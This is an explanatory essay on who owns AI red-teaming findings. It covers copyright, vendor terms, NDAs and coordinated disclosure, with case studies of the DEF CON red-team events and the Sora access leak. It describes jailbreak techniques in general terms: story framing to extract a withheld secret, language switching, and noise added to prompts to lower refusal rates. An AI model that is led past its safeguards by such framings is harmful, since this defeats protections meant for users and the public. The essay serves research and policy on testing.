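# Who owns the results of AI red teaming, and how disputes over sharing them are resolved

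## What a red-team finding consists of, and what can be owned

Red teaming means attacking an AI model to find out how it fails. The term comes from computer security, where a red team tries to break into its own side's systems. Attacks on chatbots usually consist of ordinary text. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it past its safeguards. A finding is what a test establishes about a model, together with the evidence for it.

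Red-team findings are valuable to both testers and vendors, for different reasons. The tester, who may be an academic, a contractor or a hobbyist, wants pay or credit and often wants to publish. The vendor, the company that makes or supplies the model, wants the details early enough to fix the flaw and wants to keep them from copycats. It may also want to avoid embarrassment. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) raises the concern that AI companies will follow social media platforms, which can avoid bad headlines and lawsuits by limiting what outside researchers see.

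Sometimes a third party organises the testing as a public event or competition and needs results to show for it. A platform that hosts such contests, or pays rewards on a vendor's behalf, may want to reuse the recorded attacks in its own products. Governments want evidence on which to base rules and early warning of national security dangers, and sometimes have their own reasons for keeping a result secret.

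### One session, taken apart

Suppose a vendor has instructed its chatbot never to reveal the endings of detective novels. A tester writes a 200-word scene in which a retired inspector tells a grandchild about old cases, and asks the model to continue it. In the model's continuation, the inspector names the murderer. The tester writes four pages on how the model is more likely to reveal a secret inside a story, and sends everything to the organiser of a red-teaming event, who adds it to several thousand other sessions.

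That small success has produced at least six things, and the law treats them differently. The table shows each one's status under US law before anyone has signed a special agreement.

| Part of the finding | Who can own it | Who holds it | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (the 200-word scene) | The tester, through copyright | Tester and vendor | The tester, as far as the wording goes |
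| Technique (putting the question inside a story) | Nobody, once it is public | Anyone who has learned it | Nobody, unless the person publishing owes a duty of secrecy |
| Model output (the inspector's answer) | Probably nobody | Tester and vendor | Nobody through copyright; the vendor only through a contract |
| Server log | Nobody owns the facts in it | The vendor | The vendor, by keeping it |
| Written report | The tester, or the tester's employer | Whoever receives a copy | The copyright owner, as far as the wording goes |
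| Pooled dataset | The organiser, but only the selection and arrangement | The organiser and anyone it supplies | The organiser, by keeping it; each tester for their own prompts |

### What copyright reaches

The US Copyright Act protects original works of authorship fixed in a tangible medium, but not ideas, procedures or methods. The inspector scene is protected once the tester types it. A one-line prompt probably isn't, because a few ordinary words contain too little original expression. The technique isn't protected either, however clever it is. Anyone who reads about it can use it to write a different scene, such as one with a ship's captain, without infringing the tester's copyright. This is a problem for testers because the technique is usually the valuable part of a finding.

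The leading US case on whether a machine can be the author of the output is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine and tried to register the copyright in a picture it had made. The Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the refusal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, which left standing the appeals court's rule that a human being must be the author in the first instance. The Supreme Court did not rule on the merits, and it could still take up the question in a later case (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*).

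Thaler claimed a picture that the machine had made on its own, whereas the tester contributed 200 words of fiction. The Copyright Office addressed this more common situation in a January 2025 report, which concluded, according to the legal information site Terms.Law, that prompts alone do not establish authorship of the output. So the inspector's confession most likely belongs to no one, though the tester still owns any of their own sentences that the model repeated. In automated red teaming, one model writes the attacks on another, so the prompt may also have no human author. In that case, the whole transcript falls outside copyright.

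The written report is the easiest part to own. Copyright in it belongs to the person who wrote it or, if writing it was part of a job, to the employer. A freelance contractor normally keeps the copyright unless a signed document transfers it. Copyright protects only the wording, so a journalist can restate the report's conclusions in new sentences without infringing it. Reports that federal employees write as part of their duties carry no US copyright, but an agency can still leave them unpublished.

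US law protects a pooled dataset, as a collection of facts, only if someone has shown originality in selecting or arranging its contents. An organiser who gathers every session in the order it arrived has shown very little originality. The European Union also gives a separate right to those who invest substantially in building a database. Each prompt still belongs to its writer, so an organiser who wants to release the dataset needs permission from many people, and usually gets it through the entry form.

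### Secrets and possession

Trade secret law can cover what copyright leaves out, including methods. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies only if its holder takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because it is secret. A tester who has told nobody about the story trick might hold a trade secret in it. Once the trick is posted on a public forum, a court order cannot make it secret again.

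The vendor's position is little better when the flaw is in a public product. The Act treats reverse engineering and independent discovery as lawful ways of learning a secret. Someone who finds a weakness by talking to a chatbot has learned it from the product, so the vendor would need a contract to keep that person silent.

Control of the server log depends mostly on possession rather than ownership. The log can contain much that the tester never sees, such as which safety filter the conversation triggered and whether the vendor's staff reviewed it. The vendor has this information on its own machines, and a tester who wants to know how often the same trick has worked for other people has no property right to demand an answer.

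### What the vendors' terms give

Most of the remaining control comes from contracts, starting with the general terms every user accepts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals who use ChatGPT. Users keep their rights in what they type and own what they receive, and OpenAI assigns to them "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in the output. The same clause appears in OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and in the January 1, 2026 version of its agreement for businesses and developers. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks policy changes, records that version on its page *OpenAI Business Terms*.

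The words "if any" matter because a vendor cannot transfer a copyright that never existed. In effect, the user gets OpenAI's promise not to claim the output against them. The clause operates only "as between you and OpenAI", so the user cannot enforce it against anyone else.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly assign Anthropic's rights in outputs to users, but only if users comply with the terms, which forbid bypassing Anthropic's protective measures. Anthropic could therefore argue that a jailbreaker never received the rights in the jailbroken output. The jailbreaker would probably lose nothing, since there were probably no rights to receive, but the condition means a tester can't rely much on the ownership clause.

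Users also give vendors permission to use their conversations, on terms that differ considerably between consumer and business accounts. OpenAI may use consumers' inputs and outputs to develop and improve its services, although users can opt out of model training. Anthropic also offers consumers an opt-out, but it still trains on conversations flagged for safety review, for purposes that include detecting harmful content and advancing its safety research. Jailbreaks are among the conversations most likely to be flagged.

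Reporting the flaw can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* invites users to report harmful outputs, for instance with the thumbs-down button, and the consumer terms count that click as feedback. Anthropic then stores the related conversation and may train on it regardless of the user's settings. It may also use the feedback however it chooses without paying, so the tester has in effect granted it a free licence. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* gives a retention period of five years for feedback, compared with 30 days for ordinary chats if the user has refused training.

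Customers who pay for access through an API, which lets software call a model directly, get better terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training models on customers' inputs and outputs and require it to treat both as the customer's confidential information. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI likewise promised not to use customer content to improve its services without explicit consent. It had to delete that content when the contract ended, but could keep "Abusive Customer Content", defined as inputs or outputs that violated the agreement's restrictions. One of those restrictions forbade bypassing safety mitigations, so the definition covered jailbreak transcripts.

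### What the terms forbid

The restrictions apply much more directly to testing than to publishing. OpenAI bars consumers and business customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic specifically forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection (planting hostile instructions in material that a model reads) "without prior authorization". That wording comes from a version of the policy in force since November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that company policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. It reviewed seven large developers and found none that fully protected outside testers.

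A vendor that bans testing without authorisation can offer permission in exchange for confidentiality, which is roughly how the jailbreak bounties that vendors have run work. Testers who go ahead without permission risk losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had already suspended researchers without warning or a chance to appeal. They also reported, based on informal discussions with others in the field rather than a survey, that the uncertainty led some researchers to share their results only with a small circle of personal contacts and others to delay disclosing the most sensitive ones.

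OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* lists red teaming and the potential for misuse among the research topics that interest the company. In a 2024 copy of the policy, archived by the terms-of-service project ToS;DR, OpenAI welcomed research publications about the API and did not require advance notice. A researcher could fairly read this policy as an invitation to publish, and another OpenAI document as a ban on the experiments that the publication would describe.

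A few narrower clauses could also catch a tester who publishes:

- In its May 2025 business agreement OpenAI forbade either party to put the other's name on its website or in its media without written permission. Read literally, this covers a customer's blog post about a flaw in ChatGPT. OpenAI presumably had marketing in mind, and might treat its publication policy as the permission, but where the two documents conflict the agreement outranks the policy.
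- OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude ChatGPT's voice output from the rights that users receive, and forbid distributing it as a standalone recording. Someone who jailbreaks the model by speaking to it may therefore have trouble releasing the audio.
- Anthropic forbids consumers to use its services for conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". Whether that reaches an accurate but embarrassing report is open to argument.
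- Anthropic requires authorisation before anyone trains an AI model on its outputs. This affects pooled datasets, since a common reason to want attack data is to train a filter that recognises attacks. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let business customers build such classifiers from outputs, provided that they did not distribute or sell them.

All of these are promises between a vendor and its customer. If the tester posts the inspector scene online, a newspaper that never agreed to the vendor's terms can report on it without breaching them, so the vendor's complaint is against the tester alone. That dispute is unlikely to reach a public courtroom. OpenAI's consumer terms require the parties to try to settle informally and then go to individual arbitration, where a hired decision-maker resolves the dispute in private, with an exception for court orders to stop abuse of the service. Anthropic's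 commercial terms are similar, with arbitration after 45 days of talks. I expect most such disputes to end much earlier, with a suspended account or a negotiated delay in publication.

### Assignment, licence and the NDA

When a vendor or organiser wants more than the general terms provide, it asks the tester for a specific agreement, which can deal with rights through an assignment or a licence. An assignment transfers ownership. If the tester assigns the inspector scene to the organiser, the tester may then reuse it only as far as the organiser permits. A licence gives someone else permission to use the work without changing who owns it. OpenAI's service terms contain a typical broad licence. People who share a customised version of ChatGPT keep their rights in the material they put into it, but they grant OpenAI a worldwide, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to copy, modify and distribute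 it.

The difference between licensing the copyright and assigning it matters less than it sounds. A tester who keeps the copyright but has granted a licence that broad cannot stop the vendor from training on the prompt or showing it to a contractor. A tester who has assigned everything but received back the right to publish after 60 days can still publish, which is what most researchers care about. Knowing who owns the material is therefore not enough to tell who may use it or who may publish it. Those permissions are also all there is to settle for the technique and the output, which probably have no owner.

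A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids a person to reveal specified information. It can cover ideas and facts, which copyright does not protect. The confidentiality clause in Anthropic's commercial terms is typical. The recipient may use the other side's confidential information only for the purposes of the contract, may share it only with staff and advisers who need it and have accepted similar duties, and must destroy it on request. These duties do not cover information that becomes public through no fault of the recipient, or that the recipient obtains lawfully from someone else or develops independently. The recipient may also disclose information when the law requires it.

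In the detective-novel session, an NDA with the vendor would stop the tester from describing the story trick, even in new words. It would not stop a stranger who found the same trick independently, and once the stranger published it, a clause like Anthropic's would normally release the tester too. Until then, the vendor is in a strong position. In OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, for example, each side accepts that money alone would not make up for a leak, which makes it easier to seek a court order against disclosure.

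Under the ordinary API terms, much of this secrecy protects the tester. Anthropic has to keep a customer's prompts and outputs confidential, but the customer may reveal them. A vendor that wants the tester to keep those prompts secret has to negotiate that separately.

### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security has an older practice for deciding when to publish, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw to the vendor privately, the vendor confirms and repairs it, and the finder publishes after the repair or after an agreed delay, often 90 days. This gives the vendor time to fix the flaw while still giving the finder credit. Without a deadline, a vendor could postpone publication forever by never finishing the repair.

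OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* sets out how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software, including those its AI agents find. For flaws in its own products, OpenAI issues entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue that assigns a number to each known software vulnerability, and credits the outside researchers who report them (OpenAI, 2025). The policy for its own products covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data, so it does not obviously cover a chatbot naming a fictional murderer.

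Jailbreaks fit the procedure badly in other ways too. A software bug usually comes from a particular piece of faulty code, and a patch fixes it. The story trick exploits a general tendency of the model, so the vendor may make it work less often without ever being able to announce a fix, and then nobody can say when the delay should end. The trick may also work on several companies' models, so the tester has to decide whether to warn one vendor or all of them. Longpre and colleagues found no agreement among researchers in 2024 on whether to notify companies before publishing, or on whether to release the prompts. Testers, organisers and vendors have therefore had to settle these points case by case, usually in the rules of a particular event or programme.

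## The DEF CON public events and their negotiated data releases

The Generative Red Team Challenge was the first large public event to need such rules. It ran from August 11 to 13, 2023, at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. Three groups organised it: AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists; SeedAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for wider access to AI; and Humane Intelligence, which reviews AI products for safety and ethical problems. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models. Scale AI, which already did data work for most of these companies, built the platform.

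The organisers counted 2,244 participants, who exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (2023). Each participant had 50 minutes at a locked-down laptop to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible, including extracting a hidden credit card number and getting a model to describe a nonexistent mountain range as real. Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

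### Getting the vendors to agree

Sven Cattell, the mathematician who founded AI Village, recounts in its *Generative Red Team Recap* how the event almost didn't happen. A few vendors had shown interest during 2022, but after ChatGPT came out that November, people began posting its failures online without warning OpenAI first. Cattell offered to coordinate the disclosure of anything the hackers found. His friends at the vendors understood, "but the lawyers and communications people did not", and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel.

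Austin Carson, the founder of SeedAI, revived the plan. He arranged a trial with community college students in March, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy took an interest. The event needed API keys that would keep working however often people asked for forbidden material. Scale solved this problem because it already stored keys for many of the vendors. Even so, the companies weren't convinced until the White House got involved, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* (2023).

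At the end of the negotiations, the organisers also agreed to anonymise the models, which was easier with so many of them, and to wait six months before disclosing the findings, following a process similar to the one for software vulnerabilities. "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like," Cattell told CyberScoop. The publication expected the final report to avoid comparing the companies' models.

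In return, the hackers got permission to attack the models without violating any terms of service, as Cattell noted. The vendors got far more testers than they could hire. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that red teaming at scale was something "you just can't do internally".

### The release plan and what came of it

The organisers described their data plans a week before the event, in Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31* (2023). They would collect every input and response, and record which challenge the participant was attempting. An optional survey would ask about gender, race, education and experience. The organisers would not link repeat sessions by the same participant. They promised to remove obvious identifiers from the dataset, meaning the names of the models and their owners.

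In the original invitation, *AI Village at DEF CON announces largest-ever public Generative AI Red Team* (2023), AI Village promised to publish what the organisers learned and expected participants to follow a "hacker hippocratic oath". Neither announcement covers who would own the prompts or what licence participants were granting, though the sign-up terms may have.

The vendors were to receive the data first. On August 29, 2023, Alan Mislove of the White House science office wrote that the organisers would give it to the vendors so that they could improve their models. A full report would follow, and the organisers "hope to make data available to approved researchers". Vendors that hosted their own models could presumably have read the attacks in their server logs as they arrived.

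The organisers had been more definite than Mislove about outside researchers, who were to receive the scrubbed data in mid- to late September 2023 if they accepted three conditions:

- They would hold back their papers until February 10, 2024.
- They would let the event's "stakeholders" review each paper by January 10.
- They would delete every copy of the data by February 15.

The stakeholders included the AI companies, so the review clause gave them a month's notice of anything unwelcome, but no stated right to block it. The deletion clause was arguably harsher. A researcher who published on the first permitted day could keep the data for only five more days. After that, they could not rerun the analysis to answer a critic until the full public release, which the organisers planned for August 2024. Even so, NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers* (2023) mentions several proposals from leading researchers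 within 24 hours of the call.

Some totals came out within weeks in a slide deck called *Generative Red Team Challenge*. It lists 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702, and breaks the conversations down by challenge. The deck is public, although its closing slide is marked "Confidential + Proprietary".

The main findings were due in February 2024 but appeared in a transparency report at the start of April, when *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) covered them. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints long extracts from the report. The report's five authors included staff of Google and Cohere, two of the companies being tested, and every partner received a copy for review before publication. The authors say they carried out the analysis independently.

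The transparency report names the participating companies but gives results only by type of challenge, so nobody outside the event could tell which company's model had produced a given result. In April 2024, ITPro Today reported the highest and lowest success rates, which were 76% for submitted attempts to produce faulty arithmetic and 20% for attempts to make a model excuse human rights violations.

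A reasonable argument for leaving the names out was that a league table would have compared unlike things, since some vendors had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied complete systems with extra filters. But researchers could have allowed for that if they had known which model was which, and the transparency report lists the missing labels among the difficulties of the analysis. The anonymity wasn't complete either, and CyberScoop reported that NVIDIA's model had more protections than some of the others.

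The data was on Humane Intelligence's GitHub page by April 2024, four months before the promised date. The transparency report calls it the largest "semi-public" dataset of its kind. The passage announcing the release doesn't mention a licence. This is probably a small risk for researchers, because copyright covers little of a typical transcript. A company training a commercial filter on the data would have more reason to worry about the longer prompts.

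Humane Intelligence, which also ran a US government exercise in 2024, used the data for its own contest. With support from Google's charitable arm, it offered $10,000 in prizes for models that predict whether a prompt will elicit errors or bias.

### A procedure for disputed flaws

The 2023 event rewarded single conversations in which a model misbehaved, and the judges sometimes disagreed about whether it had. One challenge was to make a model call one group of people less valuable than another. A participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions. Some judges thought the model was only describing the profession's value to society, but Rumman Chowdhury, the co-founder of Humane Intelligence, thought the answer met the challenge.

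In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a procedure for settling such arguments, adapting coordinated disclosure to problems that don't fit the usual definition of a software vulnerability. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". A spam filter that misses one email isn't flawed in this sense, because people expect it to miss some. A report is useful when it describes an easy, repeatable way around the filter.

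The definition works only if the vendor has written down what the model is for, so the proposal relies on the model card, a document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits. Vendors would extend the card to the whole system, including any safety filters, and make its claims precise enough to test. A tester would then submit sample inputs and outputs, with an argument that they contradict the card. The vendor would first check that the samples support the argument and then decide whether the behaviour breaches the card. It could reject the report because it was out of scope or because the samples were unrepresentative. The tester could appeal any rejection to a panel of independent adjudicators.

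In ordinary software disclosure, a tester whose report the vendor rejects can only publish it and argue in public. Cattell and colleagues think this works badly for claims about bias or safety, because a tester can pick out damning examples and a vendor can cite internal figures that nobody else can check. Their panel could ask to see those figures, and would then decide with the vendor whether the figures were too sensitive to show the tester.

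One weakness is that a vendor can avoid having flaws counted against its model by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the card for a model from the French company Mistral was too sparse for their process. They suggest a "common use" clause, which would bring a use into scope once enough people had adopted it, even if the vendor had never mentioned it. They don't specify how many people would be enough, and the vendor would often be the only one with the usage figures.

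### The second event, step by step

The organisers tried the procedure at DEF CON in August 2024. This time there was one model and everyone knew whose it was: OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with a safety filter called WildGuard. Staff from Ai2 and from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-science nonprofit UL Research Institutes, sat at a table in the corner as the "vendor panel". Two pages set out the rules in advance, AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* and AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*:

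1. The tester reads the model card and looks for a claim that seems false or a hazard that the card leaves out.
2. The tester runs enough prompts to show how often the model fails, using either a web page built by the security startup Dreadnode or Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's testing software.
3. The tester submits a written report with the data attached.
4. The vendor panel accepts or rejects the report. If the report leads to a change in the model card, the tester earns a bounty.
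5. A tester who disagrees with a rejection can ask independent experts to mediate.
6. After the event, the organisers publish every report, appeal, prompt and response.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the grand prize for the best single submission. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* (2024), Shea-Blymyer describes starting with a jailbreak that switched between languages. The panel suggested improvements, and the report earned a first bounty after Shea-Blymyer added some statistics.

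Shea-Blymyer then talked to an organiser and realised that the real target was the model card. The card didn't mention legal advice, so Shea-Blymyer asked OLMo to summarise laws that didn't exist, including an "AI Sanitation Bill" for food trucks in Nevada, and OLMo made up their contents. The panel replied that the eight prompts in the report were promising but a top-tier bounty needed 20, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more. Ai2 added a warning to the card that the model may give professional advice by accident and is no substitute for a qualified person.

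In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report that 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 pool. They do not give the number of reports accepted, but they say that the panel sent most submissions back at the first stage of review, most often because the tester had shown only one example of a known weakness.

This standard caused the main dispute of the weekend. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that the panel changed the rules after half a day of judging. It raised the bounty tenfold, to $500, for reports that changed the model card, and created a $50 tier for single prompts that worked. It then judged every existing report again and paid more than 20 bounties. Most were for jailbreaks, which testers could mass-produce, so the panel then barred jailbreaks from the $50 tier. It also began to require submissions in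 English, because the judges struggled to grade samples in Japanese or Korean.

Dustin Farley, a newcomer to AI testing, did well despite these changes. McGregor and colleagues describe an unnamed "security engineer", evidently Farley, who was frustrated when the panel refused single prompts and again when it later disqualified jailbreaks. Farley's *Generative Red Team 2 Review* (2024) describes more data as the remedy. Farley showed that adding noise to prompts cut the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%, and the panel added those numbers to the model card. Farley earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid, including $1,000 for the best body of work. The panel rejected one of the later reports, and another lapsed because Farley ran out of time to add the statistics.

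The data was released quickly. Dreadnode hosts it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where it has about 121,000 rows and was last updated on September 20, 2024, six weeks after the event. It includes every request that participants sent to OLMo, according to AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset*. Ai2 and its partners also published the changes to the model card. Shea-Blymyer and Farley could describe their attacks in detail under their own names, without the embargo that applied to researchers in 2023.

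### Whether mediation can work with a volunteer

There is little evidence on how well the appeals worked. The announcement had promised several independent experts, but a flowchart in the later strategy guide shows an appeal body made up of the event's organisers. McGregor and colleagues describe volunteers who took the participants' side and helped them repair their reports, and much discussion at the panel's table, but no ruling by outsiders. Most disagreements seem to have ended when the panel explained what further evidence it wanted and the tester either got it or gave up.

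This worked partly because the vendor, Ai2, wanted the testers to succeed. It had volunteered its model, and the card made claims that its authors knew were unachievable. A more defensive vendor could reasonably have refused the winning report, because other Ai2 documentation, which participants never saw, already ruled out legal advice. While reading reports, the panel also discovered that the event's set-up had weakened WildGuard. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer. A company worried about bad publicity could have blamed this for every successful jailbreak, and the testers had no way to check whether that was true.

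Mediation can be useful even when companies take part voluntarily. Companies choose to run bug bounties, for example, and the platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne offer appeals or mediation when a tester and a company disagree. In the CVE system, the nonprofit MITRE can settle disputes over entries that other organisations issue. Cattell and colleagues expect vendors and testers to resolve the great majority of AI reports directly, as they do with software.

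However, a panel that judges AI flaws would depend on the vendor at more points. The vendor writes the card, holds the internal data and makes any repair. Cattell and colleagues don't explain what happens if the vendor withholds the data or ignores the ruling. The panel could recommend publication, so its power would come mostly from the tester's freedom to publish. Ai2 had accepted full publication before anyone found a flaw. In 2023, by contrast, a ruling against an unnamed company after a six-month wait would have put very little pressure on it. An appeal probably can't bind a vendor that takes part voluntarily unless the vendor gives up control over publication at the start.

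The workload would be a problem even for a willing vendor. McGregor and colleagues compare each of the 200 reports to a small peer review, and the panel needed advice from legal experts, among others. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes judges reading the reports by hand, nonstop, all weekend. The reports covered one small model and came from a fairly uniform crowd of hackers. McGregor and colleagues suggest filtering submissions by the tester's track record, which would save time but make it harder for someone like Farley to have a report considered. The organisers had also predicted that some disputes would be impossible to decide, because "lying with statistics is possible on both sides".

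### The third event

For 2025 the organisers changed the target again. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* says that findings from both earlier events came "in formats difficult for vendors to use at-scale". A 2023 transcript shows that a model once produced a bad output, but someone has to read it and decide what to change. The 2024 reports contained better evidence, but the software gave testers no way to label each output as harmful or harmless. Testers had to explain their judgements in free text, which a vendor can't easily feed into its own tests.

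AI Village says the 2023 event "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws". If so, the anonymity and the embargo protected the vendors from very little, though nobody could have known this when they negotiated the terms. The 2024 event did uncover new failures, and it showed that some of the evaluations behind the model card were faulty, so the card had given false assurance.

An evaluation is a set of inputs with code that checks the model's outputs, and a vendor can rerun it on every new version of its model. The third event offered bounties to people who could show that an evaluation was incomplete or wrong. This largely avoids the argument over acceptance, because no vendor has to admit that its own model is flawed. The evaluations are open source, so a tester who finds an error can publish a correction for any vendor to use.

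It isn't clear how far the plan got. The announcement invited people to DEF CON in August 2025 and said the event would run online "in about a month". In June 2026 AI Village's programme page still showed the same notice and listed no results.

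## The artists who leaked Sora over unpaid testing

Most of the DEF CON testers were unpaid, and the organisers recruited them easily. But OpenAI's use of unpaid testers led to a protest in November 2024, when a group of artists with early access to Sora, its unreleased video generator, opened the tool to the public.

### What OpenAI offered the artists

Sora turned written descriptions into short videos. OpenAI first showed it in February 2024 and gave selected filmmakers and artists early access. It soon published their reactions in *Sora first impressions*, where the director Paul Trillo described feeling "unchained as a filmmaker". OpenAI also commissioned five filmmakers to make shorts with the model for the Tribeca film festival, according to Tribeca's *SORA Shorts*.

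By November about 300 artists had access. One of them was Jake Elwes, who had worked with machine learning for nearly a decade and whom OpenAI had invited in October. Neither side seems to have released the agreement that the artists accepted, but their public statements give its main terms:

- The artists understood that they would be "early testers, red teamers and creative partners".
- They received free, unlimited use of Sora but no fee.
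- They could enter a film in a competition. OpenAI would screen the work of "a select few" and use it to show what Sora could do.
- They had to use the tool responsibly and keep confidential details secret during development, according to OpenAI's statement in The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). They did not have to use Sora or give feedback.
- They needed OpenAI's approval for every output before sharing it, according to the protesters.

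The protesters didn't say how many films OpenAI would pick. RightsTech's *Sora Heralds a New Form of Filmmaking* (2025) counts 10 artists or teams in Sora Selects, a showcase of short films that was probably the result of the competition. If so, there was one winning entry for every 30 of the 300 testers. OpenAI put $3 million into the showcase. It isn't clear how much of this reached the filmmakers, but it would have been enough to pay each tester $10,000.

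It's also unclear how much red teaming the artists did. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* describes external red teamers in nine countries who tested more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024. Some of the artists may have belonged to this group, but most of them were probably testing less formally, by making films and telling OpenAI what went wrong.

### Three hours on Hugging Face

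On November 26, 2024, the protesters put up a page on Hugging Face under the name "PR-Puppets". Anyone could type a prompt and get a video of up to ten seconds. Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the code, found that the page sent each request to OpenAI's servers using the same login details.

The model never left OpenAI's computers, though some news outlets got this wrong. Artnet, for example, reported that the artists had leaked Sora's code. Because the model stayed on OpenAI's computers, the incident was much less damaging than a theft of the model itself, as Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*. OpenAI could also end it at will, and after three hours the company cut off early access for all the artists, including those who had nothing to do with the protest.

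By then, visitors had made 217 videos, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024). They had signed nothing, so they could post the videos without asking OpenAI. The protesters had found a way around the approval rule, but they had also given strangers access to a model whose safeguards the red teamers were still testing.

The artists were disputing the conditions of testing, and they reported no flaw in Sora in their open letter. Their leverage was a few hours of public access to the model.

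### The argument against unpaid testing

Elwes, Akten and colleagues told OpenAI in *Dear Corporate AI Overlords* that artists "are not your unpaid R&D". Gizmodo's *Artists Stick It to 'AI Overlords' and Leak OpenAI's Sora Video Generator* counted 16 authors, while other reports put the group at about 20. The artists argued that testing is work, that OpenAI profits from it, and that OpenAI's control over publication turned the testers into advertisers.

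To support the first premise, that they had worked for OpenAI, the artists listed bug testing, feedback and experimental work. OpenAI's spokesperson came close to conceding this by saying that hundreds of artists had "shaped Sora's development, helping prioritize new features and safeguards". A company that wanted this advice from consultants would expect to pay for it. But plenty of people try unfinished software for fun or to get ahead of their competitors, without expecting wages. An artist who made a film with Sora may therefore have been working for OpenAI, for themselves, or both.

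The artists cited OpenAI's $150 billion valuation as evidence that it profits. The valuation shows that OpenAI could have afforded a fee, but not how much the testers had added to a product that had no customers yet. The artists' argument about publicity was stronger. They thought a possible screening was small compensation for the marketing value OpenAI received, and companies regularly pay well-known people to be seen with a product.

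The premise about control is the most relevant to people who test AI models, because a vendor that decides which outputs the public sees can release the impressive ones and hold back the failures. The public then sees respected artists who seem to have chosen the tool freely, and can't tell which outputs the vendor withheld. The artists called this "art washing", meaning that OpenAI was using their reputations to improve its own.

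OpenAI had a plausible reason to check outputs before release, since an unfinished video model might produce a convincing fake of a real person. Even at the public launch, it limited uploads of people while it worked on its protections against deepfakes, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here*. But that risk wouldn't justify blocking a clip that was merely ugly or critical of the company. The open letter gives no example of such a block, and OpenAI's statement, as Gizmodo printed it, doesn't mention approval. Outsiders can't tell from these whether OpenAI used the approval rule for safety, for publicity or hardly at all.

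Elwes also justified the leak by arguing that artists needn't respect OpenAI's intellectual property because OpenAI hadn't respected theirs. The company had never disclosed what it trained Sora on. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in March 2024 that she wasn't sure whether the data included YouTube videos. Any artist whose work OpenAI had copied would share this separate grievance, and paying the testers wouldn't have settled it.

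### OpenAI's defence and the artists who stayed

OpenAI answered that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to use the tool or give feedback. It said it was glad to have offered free access and would keep supporting artists through grants and events. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'* adds that OpenAI encouraged the artists to give honest feedback.

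The artists could stop at any moment without penalty, which is a good reason to think OpenAI didn't force them to work. They were not in the position of employees, and I doubt that many of them could have won a claim for wages. But this doesn't show that OpenAI was right to pay nothing for the feedback it received and used.

Elwes argued that artists who accept "crumbs" create a race to the bottom. If enough artists will test for nothing, a company has no reason to pay any of them, so each artist who agrees weakens the others' bargaining position. Elwes also admitted to being in a position to risk a quarrel with a large technology company, and did not want to criticise artists who were simply excited by the tool.

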